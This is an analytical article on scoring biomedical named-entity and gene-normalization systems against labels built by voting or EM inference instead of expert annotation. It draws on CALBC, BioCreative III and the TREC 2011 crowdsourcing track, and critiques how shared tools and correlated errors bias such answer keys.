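That rule is strict: if two taggers' marks share only one word, they match only when the extra word has at most about a fifth of the shared word's weight. Suppose the protein name "IL-7" occurs in one abstract in 3,000, and one tagger marks "IL-7" while another marks "human IL-7". With the usual logarithmic weights, the marks match only if "human" occurs in at least one abstract in five; otherwise the vote is split.

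A name entered the corpus if at least two of the four taggers had marked it. When matching marks differed in length, the project kept the shorter one. The first corpus, SSC-I, contained 1,121,705 names in 100,000 abstracts: 317,211 species, 300,637 diseases, 275,235 genes and proteins, and 228,622 chemicals. Expert-labelled collections at the time held a few thousand documents at most.

### The first challenge

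The project then invited other research groups to mark the names in 100,000 abstracts, and gave them another 50,000 with voted labels. The twelve groups that took part could train a tagger on the voted labels or use one they already had. Rebholz-Schuhmann and colleagues scored each system, including the partners' own, on a random sample of 1,000 abstracts. The table gives F-measures in percent for the systems that covered at least three of the four types. Systems are listed by the codes the organisers assigned.

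| System | Relation to SSC-I | Species | Diseases | Chemicals | Genes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | trained on it | 93 | 87 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| P11 | trained on it | 93 | 89 | 84 | 73 | 85 |
| P03 | voter | 79 | 71 | 75 | 77 | 76 |
| P04 | voter | 83 | 69 | 82 | 66 | 75 |
| P02 | voter | 69 | 76 | 68 | 59 | 68 |
| P10 | outside annotator | 84 | 78 | – | 40 | 68 |
| P01 | voter | 71 | 82 | 49 | 66 | 67 |
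| P14 | trained on it | 69 | 62 | 51 | 52 | 58 |
| P08 | outside annotator | 56 | 51 | 20 | 12 | 35 |
| P15 | outside annotator | 42 | 32 | 17 | 18 | 27 |
| P09 | outside annotator | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two best systems had trained on the voted labels, and on average they beat all four taggers that had voted on those labels. A tagger trained on voted labels learns their patterns, including where they cut names short and which names they leave out. Each voting tagger follows its own patterns and loses points whenever the others outvote it. Rebholz-Schuhmann and colleagues correctly conclude that the labels were homogeneous enough for a trained program to reproduce, but a program can reproduce consistent mistakes as easily as correct labels.

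Most of the outside annotators did far worse than the voters. Part of the gap comes from the voters' usual advantage, because a partner's mark needed agreement from only one other partner to count as correct, while an outsider's needed agreement from two. The rest could reflect weak taggers or different conventions about what counts as a name, and the challenge had no expert labels to separate these explanations. P09 marked very few names. P16, which was trained on the hand-labelled GENIA corpus, scored 28 percent on genes.

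P10, an outsider, beat all four partners on species and three of them on diseases. Its average is low only because it marked a very large number of genes. For species it used the taxonomy of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), as did three of the four partners. P15 used a different source and scored 42 percent on species. This pattern would be expected if sharing a dictionary with the partners raised P10's score, but two systems are too few to prove that it did.

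### A second answer key

After the challenge, the project built another corpus, SSC-II, with votes from the participants, and scored everyone again. It left out the participants who had trained on SSC-I, and this time a name needed three votes. These are the F-measures on genes, in percent:

| System | Against SSC-I | Against SSC-II |
|---|---|---|
| P01 (partner) | 66 | 63 |
| P02 (partner) | 59 | 47 |
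| P03 (partner) | 77 | 59 |
| P04 (partner) | 66 | 59 |
| P10 (participant) | 40 | 54 |
| P16 (participant) | 28 | 47 |
| P15 (participant) | 18 | 35 |
| P08 (participant) | 12 | 33 |
| P09 (participant) | 2 | 3 |

The partners' average fell from 67 to 57 percent and the average of the participants other than P09 rose from about 25 to 42, although none of the taggers had changed. On diseases and species, every partner lost between one and nine points and most participants gained a few, which changed the order at the top. P01 had led P10 on diseases by 82 to 78, but trailed it by 77 to 81 against SSC-II.

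Rebholz-Schuhmann and colleagues attribute the participants' gains to the inclusion of their votes. That is probably the main reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The threshold also went from two votes to three, the number of systems voting changed, ranging from six on chemicals to nine on genes, and the SSC-II scores come from 1,030 documents instead of 1,000. It is also unclear who voted. The 2011 paper lists only participants as the source of SSC-II in one place, but refers to contributions from both participants and partners in another. Chowdhury and Lavelli (2011), in *Assessing the Practical Usability of an Automatically Annotated Corpus*, describe SSC-II as the work of both. The label counts also suggest this, since about 97 percent of the gene names in SSC-I reappear in SSC-II, which would be surprising if the partners' marks no longer counted. A clean test would keep the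 documents and the threshold fixed and add or remove one system's votes at a time.

Scores against SSC-II have another weakness. The organisers admitted systems to the panel based on their scores against SSC-I, so systems that resembled the four partners' systems were more likely to get a vote. They then tried thresholds from two to six votes and chose the one that gave the participants the highest average F-measure. Both choices favour a key that its own voters match easily, and neither tests whether the key is correct.

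Comparing the two corpora also shows how much the answer key depends on how it was made. When the project scored one corpus against the other, the F-measure was 92 percent for species, 79 for diseases, 74 for genes and 50 for chemicals. A chemical tagger's score therefore depends as much on the panel and the voting rule as on the tagger.

### Shared dictionaries and a false species

The partners developed their taggers separately, and the 2011 paper assumes that the taggers are independent, but they drew on much the same sources. The 2010 paper lists UniProt for genes and proteins, the NCBI taxonomy for species, and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large medical thesaurus, for diseases. For chemicals, all four partners used the same dictionary, Jochem. Rebholz-Schuhmann and colleagues report that agreement was still no higher for chemicals than for the other types.

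In the challenge, the partners averaged about 69 percent against SSC-I on chemicals, 67 on genes, and 75 or 76 on diseases and species. One partner scored only 49 percent on chemicals with the same dictionary as the others. Programs using the same dictionary can still differ in how they handle spelling variants, ambiguous words and the boundaries of names.

But agreement rates don't measure how many mistakes the taggers share. If every partner relies on Jochem, a drug missing from Jochem is likely to be missing from the vote, even if the partners disagree about much else. SSC-I and SSC-II overlap by only half on chemicals, which would fit such a dependence, although the change of threshold could also have caused the low overlap.

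In an early version of the corpus, Erasmus submitted labels from two closely related systems, which counted as two of the panel's five members. Both marked the word "as" as a species 89,044 times. The most frequent real species name in the same list, "mice", occurred 43,946 times. Under a two-vote rule, any mistake the two systems shared would pass, and this one would have added nearly a fifth to the roughly 469,000 species names in the corpus. They also both marked "absence" as a disease 5,397 times and "features" as a gene or protein 3,831 times.

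The researchers found these errors by reading through the hundred most frequent names, and they kept only one of the Erasmus submissions for the final vote. Reading the most frequent names catches a mistake repeated tens of thousands of times, but it would miss a mistake that the systems shared on a rare name. Most of the 81,654 distinct gene and protein names in that version of the corpus must have been rare.

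### The vote against an expert

Hahn, Tomanek and colleagues (2010), in *A Proposal for a Configurable Silver Standard*, measured how good such labels were for genes and proteins. An expert biologist marked 57,889 names in 3,236 Medline abstracts, and the CALBC partners ran five taggers on the same texts without seeing the expert's marks. A tagger's mark counted as correct if it overlapped the expert's by at least one word.

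The two best single taggers each reached an F-measure of 72 percent. The two-vote rule, using a similarity threshold close to CALBC's, reached 73 percent, with 86 percent precision and 64 percent recall. Requiring three votes raised precision to 95 percent but cut recall to 47 percent, which lowered the F-measure to 63 percent.

The panel gained so little because three of the five taggers found fewer than half of the names the expert had marked, which violates the jury theorem's competence condition. A name that most of the taggers miss can't win a majority. The expert had also marked protein families, which most taggers had not learned to tag, so some of the misses reflect a difference in definition that voting can't correct.

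Pooling the marks of two taggers that missed different names worked better than voting. The best pair reached 81 percent, while no rule that Hahn and colleagues tried for combining all five taggers got above 76 percent.

These figures also show how an annotator that matched the expert perfectly would score against the vote. Swapping the annotator and the reference swaps precision and recall, which leaves the F-measure unchanged. Such an annotator would therefore score 73 percent against the two-vote key, or 64 percent if the boundaries had to match exactly. In the challenge, the partners scored between 59 and 77 percent on genes, and the two best trained systems scored 73 and 81. A flawless gene tagger might well have finished in the middle of that table, though the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the abstracts and the panel differed.

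Hahn and colleagues proposed using a small expert-labelled sample to choose the voters and the threshold, then applying those settings to the whole corpus. They left open how large the sample has to be. Kafkas, Lewin and colleagues (2012) report in *CALBC* that the project's final release included several expert-labelled corpora for benchmarking the voting methods.

### Four systems scored both ways

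The CALBC papers score the challenge participants against votes and the vote against an expert, but not the same participants against both. *Generation of Silver Standard Concept Annotations from Biomedical Texts* (Oellrich, Collier and colleagues, 2015) scores four systems against both. It applies CALBC's two-vote rule to *phenotypes*, the observable signs of a disease or trait, and to related concepts such as diseases. The systems had to assign each mention a UMLS identifier, so two votes matched only if they named the same concept. In one version the marks also had to cover exactly the same words, and in the other they only had to be in the same sentence.

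Oellrich and colleagues created labels by vote for Medline abstracts, clinical trial descriptions and two sets of hospital records. One set, 99 reports from the ShARe/CLEF competition, also had expert labels. Two annotators marked the disorders, and a further step settled their disagreements. The table gives F-measures on those reports, in percent.

| System | Same sentence: vote | Same sentence: experts | Exact words: vote | Exact words: experts |
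|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBO Annotator | 64 | 7 | 21 | 3 |
| MetaMap | 64 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| cTAKES | 57 | 17 | 37 | 16 |
| BeCAS | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The vote itself | – | 27 | – | 23 |

The vote put the systems in roughly the right order with exact matching, but with sentence matching it ranked cTAKES third, even though cTAKES scored more than twice as high as either system above it against the experts' labels. Scores against the vote were far too high with both kinds of matching, partly because the experts marked only disorders, while in an example sentence from the paper the vote accepted "blood pressure" and "quality of life".

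Scored against the experts' labels, the vote had an F-score of 27 percent, compared with 17 percent for the best single system, but it was still a poor answer key. It contained about half of the experts' labels, and 82 percent of its own labels were wrong by the experts' standard. NCBO Annotator marked so much that it included nearly everything any two systems agreed on, which gave it a recall of 93 percent against the vote and a precision of 4 percent against the experts.

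All four systems were unable to find some of the missing labels. In one report, "la enlargement" meant enlargement of the left atrium. In another, the experts inferred muscle wasting from words scattered across a sentence. A fifth system of the same kind would not have helped with these.

Oellrich and colleagues also rebuilt the key with every subset of the four systems. Removing MetaMap, which had tied for first when scored against the vote, raised the key's F-measure against the experts from 27 to 33 percent. Removing BeCAS left it unchanged, and removing cTAKES lowered it to 19 percent. De-Marcos and colleagues suggest pruning panels of language models by agreement with the consensus. An evaluator who did that here would have dropped BeCAS first and cTAKES next, losing a system that improved the key and keeping MetaMap, which made it worse.

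### Training on voted labels

Voted labels can also be used as training data, and much of the evidence on CALBC concerns that use. A wrong label in an answer key changes scores directly, but one in the training data matters only if the tagger learns from it, and the researcher can still test the finished tagger on expert labels.

Chowdhury and Lavelli trained a gene tagger on the released half of SSC-I, which had about twenty times as many sentences as the expert-labelled training set they compared it with. They tested every version of the tagger on 5,000 expert-labelled sentences from BioCreative II, an earlier text-mining competition, and required name boundaries to match exactly.

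| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, 15,000 sentences | 87.6 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| CALBC, 316,869 sentences | 80.1 | 37.9 | 51.4 |
| CALBC after automatic corrections | 80.5 | 41.2 | 54.5 |
| Corrected CALBC, only sentences with a marked name | 74.6 | 53.7 | 62.4 |
| The same sentences plus the expert labels, repeated eight times | 84.7 | 71.2 | 77.4 |

Most of what the tagger marked was right, but it missed well over half of the gene names. About three quarters of the CALBC sentences have no gene marked. When one of these sentences does contain a gene name, the tagger learns from it that the name is not a gene. Removing all the sentences without a marked gene raised recall by more than twelve points but lowered precision, because the tagger also lost its correct examples of text without genes.

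A larger corpus didn't compensate for the errors. Training the tagger on a tenth of the sentences with marked names gave an F1 of 57 percent, training on three quarters of them gave 63, and training on all of them gave 62. More data can average out random errors, but not systematic ones. Training on CALBC and the expert labels together also produced a worse tagger than training on the expert labels alone.

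Hahn and colleagues also found, in a smaller experiment, that a tagger's recall was lower when the labels it was trained on had lower recall. Their two-vote labels had a recall of 64 percent, and a tagger trained on them reached 56 percent. With three votes, the labels had a recall of 47 percent and the tagger reached 38 percent.

The 86 percent benchmark favours expert training, because the training and test sentences came from the same competition and followed the same guidelines. *Evaluating gold standard corpora against gene/protein tagging solutions and lexical resources* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Kafkas and colleagues, 2013) compared gene taggers on four expert corpora. Machine-learning taggers did best on the corpus that had supplied their training data, and dictionary-based taggers with extra filtering beat them on two of the four corpora. Chowdhury and Lavelli's tagger would probably have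 scored below 86 percent even if experts had labelled the CALBC abstracts under their own guidelines.

*Training text chunkers on a silver standard corpus* (Kang, van Mulligen and Kors, 2012) reports a much smaller loss on an easier task. A *chunker* divides sentences into phrases, such as noun and verb phrases. Kang and colleagues trained three chunkers on 500 expert-labelled abstracts from GENIA, added two that can't be trained, and used the votes of all five to label abstracts from a different collection, PennBioIE. A noun phrase needed three of the five votes. They then retrained the three chunkers, once on the voted labels and once on expert labels for the same abstracts, and tested them on expert labels.

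For noun phrases, chunkers trained on the voted labels scored 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points lower in F-measure than chunkers trained on the expert labels. They scored about three points higher than chunkers trained on GENIA, so voting was a good way to adapt a chunker to new material. In a second experiment, training on ten expert-labelled abstracts plus 490 voted ones worked about as well as training on 100 to 250 expert-labelled abstracts.

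Kang and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from Chowdhury and Lavelli's. Their voted labels and test data came from the same collection, and finding phrases is easier than finding names, so the vote was probably more accurate. The vote scored 84.5 percent against expert labels for noun phrases. Kang and colleagues also set their voting thresholds by checking against expert labels, which CALBC had not done for SSC-I.

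Training on the voted labels instead of expert labels made the chunkers slightly less accurate and more alike. After training on expert labels for PennBioIE, pairs of chunkers matched each other with an average F-measure of 80.2 percent. After training on the voted labels, the average was 87.4 percent, higher than any of them scored against the experts, so they had learned to make the same mistakes. A new vote among them would look more unanimous but add less information. The combined panel scored 84.5 percent against the experts, compared with 87.2 percent when the chunkers had trained on expert labels.

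## Gene identifiers scored against labels inferred from the contestants

The CALBC vote gave every tagger the same weight, although some found far fewer names than others. In 2010 the organisers of BioCreative III, another contest for programs that process biomedical text, instead weighted each contestant's votes by its reliability, which they estimated from the contestants' own answers. Experts also labelled about a tenth of the test articles, so every contestant has scores against both the expert labels and the labels inferred from the votes.

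### The contest and its measure

The task, *gene normalization*, was to list the genes that an article mentions, each by its number in Entrez Gene, a public database. Finding a gene's name is not always enough to determine its number, because the human and mouse versions of a gene often share a name but have different numbers. In a companion exercise, some programs confused the gene WASP with the insect, according to *Overview of the BioCreative III Workshop* (Arighi, Lu and colleagues, 2011).

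The gene normalization task was easier in BioCreative II. Contestants handled only human genes in short abstracts, experts labelled all 262 test documents, and the best systems reached F-measures of 80 to 81 percent, according to *Overview of BioCreative II gene normalization*. *The gene normalization task in BioCreative III* (Lu, Kao and colleagues, 2011) used full articles and genes of any species, which is closer to what database curators work on. It had 507 test articles, but the organizers had the resources for experts to label only 50. The experts recorded a gene only if they could establish both its species and its Entrez number, according to *Benchmarking of the 2010 BioCreative Challenge III text-mining competition*.

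Fourteen teams submitted 37 runs, up to three each. One team later withdrew its only run, so the official count is 13 teams and 36 runs, but the organisers still included the withdrawn run in the vote.

Curators told the organisers that they usually stop reading a program's list after about five wrong entries. The scoring measure, *Threshold Average Precision* or TAP-*k*, is based on this habit. Every identifier in a run has a confidence score. The organisers lower a confidence cutoff until the median article has *k* wrong identifiers above it, and they ignore everything below. They then compute average precision, including the precision of the whole list down to the cutoff with the same weight as one more correct identifier.

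Suppose an article has four correct genes, and the entries above the cutoff are right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.417, the precision at the cutoff is 2/5, and the blended score is 0.413. If the cutoff had fallen after the third entry, the score would be 0.467, so wrong entries between the last correct one and the cutoff lower a run's score. A run's TAP-*k* is the average over all articles. Lu and colleagues reported it for *k* = 5, 10 and 20.

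### Grading the voters without an answer key

To weight votes by reliability, an evaluator has to know how often each voter is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this for patient records without knowing the right answers. Their model assumes that each item has one true label and that each observer has a fixed probability of assigning each possible label, given the true one. They fitted it with *expectation-maximization* (EM), which alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the observers' error rates.

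Lu and colleagues followed the two-label version in *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010). The items are all the gene identifiers that at least one team returned, so the key cannot include a gene that every team missed. A team votes "true" for an identifier by returning it and "false" by leaving it out. The method describes each team by its *sensitivity* (another name for recall) and its specificity. The procedure has four steps.

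1. Give each identifier a starting probability of being correct, equal to the share of teams that returned it.
2. Estimate each team's sensitivity by adding up the probabilities of the identifiers it returned and dividing by the sum of all the probabilities. Estimate its specificity the same way from the identifiers it left out, using the probabilities that they are wrong. In both cases, add 1 to the top of the fraction and 2 to the bottom.
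3. Recompute each identifier's probability with Bayes' rule, *p* = *πS* / (*πS* + (1 − *π*)*W*). Here *π* is the *prior*, the probability before anyone votes. *S* is the chance of seeing exactly these votes if the identifier is correct: the sensitivities of the teams that returned it, multiplied together and by one minus the sensitivity of each team that did not. *W* is the chance of the same votes if the identifier is wrong, built from the specificities in the same way.
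4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then accept every identifier with a probability of at least one half.

The result can differ from a majority vote. In a small example, five teams, A to E, vote on eight identifiers, and the prior is 0.5.

| Identifiers | Returned by | Majority vote | Starting probability | After one round | When the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
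| 1, 2, 3 | A, B and two of the others | accept | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 4 | A and B only | reject | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 5, 6, 7 | one of C, D and E | reject | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 8 | C, D and E | accept | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

In the first round, A and B get a sensitivity and specificity of 63 percent and the other three get 57 percent, because the identifiers that A and B returned had more support overall. That small difference is enough to reverse the verdicts on identifiers 4 and 8. The new verdicts raise the estimates for A and B further, and the cycle repeats until A and B reach 79 percent and the others fall to 50 percent, which is chance level. The 1 and 2 added in the second step keep the estimates from reaching 100 percent. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that plain EM often produces probabilities of exactly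 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible.

Raykar and colleagues show that the final rule is a weighted vote, in which a voter's weight is the log-odds of its sensitivity plus the log-odds of its specificity. They simulated five radiologists, two good and three poor. The vote of the best (sensitivity 90 percent, specificity 95) counts nearly ten times as much as that of the worst (55 and 58). The inferred labels ranked a cancerous lesion above a harmless one 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent when lesions were ranked by their share of votes. With one good radiologist and seven poor ones, the figures were 96.7 and 87.2 percent.

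Raykar and colleagues programmed those simulated radiologists to make errors independently, and the algorithm could also use measurements from the images. On 75 real breast lesions with four real radiologists and biopsy results, the advantage shrank to 94.4 against 93.7 percent. Jung and Lease ran EM on ten classifiers from TREC and found that a simpler sampling method usually did as well.

### What the algorithm assumes about errors

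Step 3 multiplies the teams' probabilities, which is valid only if the teams make errors independently, given whether the identifier is correct. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this assumption is not true in general, since almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer.

In the small example, Teams A and B cast the same votes on all eight identifiers. They might be one program entered twice, like the copies in the earlier three-voter panel, in which case identifier 4 really has one vote for it and three against. Because EM assumes independence, it would treat their identical votes as evidence of skill and let the copies control the answer key. A plain majority vote at least limits them to two votes out of five.

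Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) measured this effect in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* by simulating results for four medical tests, two of which tended to catch and miss the same patients. They fitted a model that assumes independence to 504,000 simulated datasets. The model overstated the sensitivity of the two linked tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst few percent of datasets. The usual checks for hidden dependence identified the linked pair only 10 to 12 percent of the time and wrongly pointed to the other two tests 50 to 65 percent of the time. For panels of language-model judges, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that ignoring dependence can change the inferred label even when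 the estimate of each judge's accuracy is right.

### Choosing 50 articles by disagreement

Lu and colleagues first used EM to decide which articles the experts should read. They drew one run at random from each team, ran the algorithm with a prior of 0.5, and computed the *entropy* of each identifier, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 0.5. They scored each article by summing the entropies of its identifiers. They repeated this 100 times with new random draws, which barely changed the top of the ranking, and sent the experts the 50 articles with the highest average scores.

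The reasoning is sound if the aim is to tell teams apart. An identifier that every team returned raises or lowers all their scores together, so an expert's time is better spent where the teams differ. But adding up entropies favours articles with many genes, so the resulting sample is unlike the rest of the test set. By the inferred labels, the chosen articles have about 36 identifiers on average, and the other 457 have about 16.

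The mix of species in the experts' labels is also odd. Human genes make up 11 percent of them, against 42 percent of the inferred labels for all 507 articles. The most common species is *Enterobacter* sp. 638, a bacterium, with 23 percent. One article contains 375 of the experts' 1,667 identifiers, about the same share, so it probably supplied nearly all of the *Enterobacter* ones.

Team 68 had limited its dictionaries to the 22 most common species, which covered 95 percent of the gene mentions in the training articles but only 44 percent in the test articles. Its TAP-20 fell from 0.41 to 0.20. The team blamed mainly the species mix and partly the selection of articles, which it thought had affected all participants equally. That seems unlikely, because articles full of unusual species lower scores most for teams that prepared for the common ones, and Team 101 had also kept only 22 species.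 The ranking on these 50 articles therefore reflects performance on hard cases, and a team that is excellent on ordinary papers could do better than its rank suggests.

### Three sets of scores

Lu and colleagues' second use of EM was to infer labels for all 507 articles from the votes of each team's best run. They then scored the runs in three settings. The table gives each team's best TAP-20 in each, with its rank in brackets.

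| Team | Expert labels, 50 articles | Inferred labels, same 50 | Inferred labels, all 507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.35 (1) | 0.36 (4) | 0.46 (3) |
| 98 | 0.33 (2) | 0.47 (1) | 0.46 (2) |
| 74 | 0.25 (3) | 0.39 (3) | 0.49 (1) |
| 101 | 0.24 (4) | 0.41 (2) | 0.45 (4) |
| 93 | 0.21 (5) | 0.31 (6) | 0.41 (5) |
| 68 | 0.20 (6) | 0.32 (5) | 0.38 (7) |
| 78 | 0.17 (7) | 0.22 (9) | 0.29 (9) |
| 89 | 0.17 (8) | 0.30 (7) | 0.31 (8) |
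| 80 | 0.16 (9) | 0.28 (8) | 0.41 (6) |
| 65 | 0.12 (10) | 0.16 (10) | 0.21 (10) |
| 97 | 0.10 (11) | 0.16 (11) | 0.19 (12) |
| 63 | 0.07 (12) | 0.14 (12) | 0.20 (11) |
| 70 | 0.07 (13) | 0.06 (13) | 0.16 (13) |

Only Teams 65 and 70 hold the same rank in all three columns, but most rank changes are small. Kendall's tau between the experts' ranking and the inferred one is 0.82 on the same 50 articles and 0.79 on all 507. Lu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of TAP-20 scores on the 50 articles, and 0.82 for TAP-5. These correlations cover all 36 runs, but runs from one team tend to score alike, so there are fewer than 36 independent comparisons.

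Lu and colleagues conclude that the inferred labels are "as effective as the gold standard for detecting good team performance". The table supports this for separating the strong teams from the rest. Teams 83, 98, 74 and 101 are the top four in every column, so the inferred labels correctly order all 36 pairs that match one of them with one of the other nine teams. But the inferred labels do no better than chance at ordering the top four. Of the six pairs among those teams, they agree with the expert labels on two when both sets of labels cover the same 50 articles, and on three when the inferred labels cover all 507.

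Team 83, which ranked first under the expert labels, scored lowest of the four under the inferred labels. Changing only the labels, on the same articles, raised the other three teams' scores by 0.14 to 0.17 and Team 83's by less than 0.01. Lu and colleagues write that scores are always higher against the inferred labels, but five runs in their own results have a lower TAP-20 against them, including two of Team 83's. Some of the change in ranking is excusable, since they found no statistically significant difference between Teams 83 and 98 under the expert labels. But Team 74 was 0.10 behind Team 83 under the expert labels and 0.03 ahead of it under the inferred ones on the same articles, so the larger set of articles can't explain that reversal.

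These shifts are less surprising given how little the inferred labels overlap with the experts'. On the 48 articles in which the experts found any genes, EM accepted 1,813 identifiers, and only 528 of them were among the experts' 1,667. Its precision was 29 percent, its recall 32 percent and its F1 30 percent. A team that returned exactly the experts' list would therefore have scored an F1 of 30 percent against the inferred labels. The organisers had picked these articles because the teams disagreed about them, so the inferred labels are probably better elsewhere. When indexers at the National Library of Medicine later marked 179 important genes in 120 of the test articles, the inferred labels contained 75 percent of them. The indexers marked only the central genes, which are easier to find. Because they left the other genes unmarked, there is no comparable figure for precision outside the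 48 articles.

On the 50 articles with expert labels, the teams' best scores averaged 0.19 against those labels and 0.28 against the inferred ones. This gap is larger than Lu and colleagues expect on the full test set, where they think the true scores would be only slightly lower than the inferred ones.

### Whether the teams were independent

Lu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this kind of scoring penalizes correct but unusual answers. They reply that a superior method, if it is independent of the others, will still agree with them more than they agree among themselves, and so will score higher. This is mathematically correct, and the agreement formula gives the same result. They grant that independence seldom holds strictly, but point out that the naive Bayes classifier also assumes independent features and often works well when the features are related.

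Unlike a naive Bayes classifier, which learns the weight of each clue from labelled examples and can therefore identify misleading ones, EM learns the weights from the votes themselves. As a result, a mistake that several teams share enters the answer key and increases the weight given to the teams that made it.

Many of the teams used the same tools and data, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. In the summaries that Lu and colleagues published with the results, four teams (68, 78, 89 and 93) describe using the same program, LINNAEUS, to recognise species, and three (70, 93 and 98) trained gene taggers on the same BioCreative II data. Seven of the 13 teams looked up gene names in Entrez Gene. Species recognition matters most, because two teams that attach a gene to the same wrong species return the same wrong identifier. The teams also added their own rules to the common tools,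 and several reported that LINNAEUS alone was not enough. Nobody measured how often the teams made the same errors.

### What the experts had already supplied

Lu and colleagues write that the expert labels influenced the inferred ones only through the choice of each team's best run. But they also lowered the algorithm's prior from 0.5 to 0.01 after finding from the experts' labels that only about 1 percent of the identifiers the teams had returned were correct.

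The new prior changes how many votes an identifier needs. Suppose all 14 teams were alike, each returning 40 percent of the correct identifiers and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Each vote for an identifier would multiply its odds of being correct by 40, and each missing vote by about 0.6. With a prior of 0.5, two votes out of 14 would give a probability of 0.80, which is enough. With a prior of 0.01, two votes would give 0.04 and three would give 0.72. Both thresholds are far below a majority, so contestants have the same kind of advantage over outside annotators as CALBC's voters had. With the lower prior, a contestant's identifier would need votes from only two other teams, because its own vote counts, while an outsider's would need three.

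An evaluator without experts could have avoided fixing the share of correct items, because the version of EM that Raykar and colleagues describe for data without other features re-estimates it in every round. Lu and colleagues report no scores for labels inferred that way or with the original value of 0.5, so the effect on the ranking is unknown.

The choice of runs would be harder to replace. Team 80's three runs scored a TAP-20 of 0.16, 0.06 and 0.05 against the expert labels, so an evaluator picking one at random would have had a two-in-three chance of giving the team's vote to a much weaker program. Lu and colleagues stress that neither piece of expert information indicated which teams were good, and each team still had only one run on the panel. But the inferred labels in the contest were made with expert help, so the result may not hold for an evaluator who has none.

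Lu and colleagues also used the expert labels to set the weights directly. They trained a program on the 14 teams' votes for 49 of the 50 expert-labelled articles, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every article. It reached a TAP-20 of 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the best team, and 0.45 when it also used the teams' confidence scores.

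## Ten classifiers scored by vote, by crowd and by expert

The gene contest's inferred labels depended partly on expert judgments, which were used to set the algorithm's prior and choose each team's run. Jung and Lease tested scoring without experts more directly. They used ten classifiers that had labelled the same 16,758 documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query. They estimated each classifier's quality in several ways that need no expert labels, then compared the estimates with its scores against 1,000 expert judgments that NIST had held back.

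### Ten ways of counting the same labels

Jung and Lease's ten classifiers were entries in the consensus task of the TREC 2011 Crowdsourcing Track, which studied how to get relevance judgments from paid online workers. Teams in this task received labels that workers had already given and had to settle on one label per document.

All the teams therefore worked from the same labels. Carpenter (2011), an entrant, describes the file in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*. It held 75,875 labels from workers for the 16,758 documents, about four and a half per document. The file identified documents, topics and workers only by number, so teams had little information besides the labels. They also got NIST's labels for another 2,275 documents, which they could use to learn which workers to trust.

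Their methods were related too. NIST's *Runs*, the official list of entries, includes several versions of EM and of Dawid and Skene's model, several schemes that weight workers by estimated trustworthiness, and one plain majority vote. NIST's *Proceedings* (2011) adds a method from Glasgow that ranks workers by who agrees with whom, roughly as a search engine ranks web pages.

Teams could differ in how they handled the many bad workers. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, in *Managing the Quality of Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, counted twice as many votes for "relevant" as for "irrelevant". They threw out 256 of the 762 workers for giving more than 80 percent of their documents the same label, and another 148 for agreeing too rarely with the other workers. Carpenter plotted 16 workers and found that of the two busiest, who gave nearly 11,000 labels between them, one always chose "relevant" and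 the other always chose "irrelevant".

If four of a document's five workers wrongly call it relevant, almost any way of combining their labels will also call it relevant. The accuracy of the classifiers' majority vote suggests that this happened often. C8 was right on only 37 percent of the NIST-labelled documents, and the other nine classifiers averaged 65 percent. If all ten had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been about 78 percent accurate. It was actually 69.1 percent accurate, slightly worse than the best single classifier, C7, at 70 percent.

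### Combining first or scoring first

Jung and Lease compared two strategies. For the usual one, *combine and score*, they built one answer key by majority vote and another by EM. The other, *score and combine*, scores each classifier against many rough answer keys and then averages the scores.

Jung and Lease tried two versions of score and combine. In *round-robin* evaluation, each classifier in turn serves as the key for the other nine, so every classifier gets nine grades to average. In *sampling*, the evaluator builds a key by picking a classifier at random for each document and copying its label. They made 1,000 such keys and averaged each classifier's grades over all of them, much as Soboroff and colleagues had done with random draws of documents.

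The strategies give different credit for a minority opinion. Suppose six of the ten classifiers call a document relevant. Against the majority vote, those six get full credit and the other four get none. Under sampling, the document counts as relevant in 60 percent of the keys, so the six average 0.6 and the four average 0.4. Sampling still penalizes a minority opinion, but less, and it gives a narrow majority less credit than a unanimous one.

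Sampling also deals with self-voting in a simple way. Each classifier supplies a tenth of the labels in an average key and always agrees with itself, so its expected agreement score is

sampling score = 0.1 + 0.9 × round-robin score

Every classifier gets the same bonus, so their order doesn't change. With enough samples, and before any significance testing, sampling and round-robin must therefore rank the classifiers identically by accuracy. Under a majority vote, though, the bonus varies from voter to voter.

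Before the final test, Jung and Lease compared ten evaluation methods on a separate set of labels from the University of Waterloo, which they also treated as expert. Majority vote was the worst at ranking the classifiers by accuracy. Across four measures (accuracy, precision, recall and specificity) and three ways of comparing rankings, sampling beat majority vote in ten of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other two. Round-robin did very well on accuracy but was near the bottom on recall. For the final test, Jung and Lease kept sampling and used EM instead of majority vote to represent the combine-and-score approach.

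Half of the 1,000 NIST-labelled documents are relevant, but the majority vote marked 673 as relevant, of which 432 were. A program that marked every document relevant would agree with the vote 67.3 percent of the time, almost as often as a perfect classifier, which would agree 69.1 percent of the time. The same two would score 50 and 100 percent against the expert labels.

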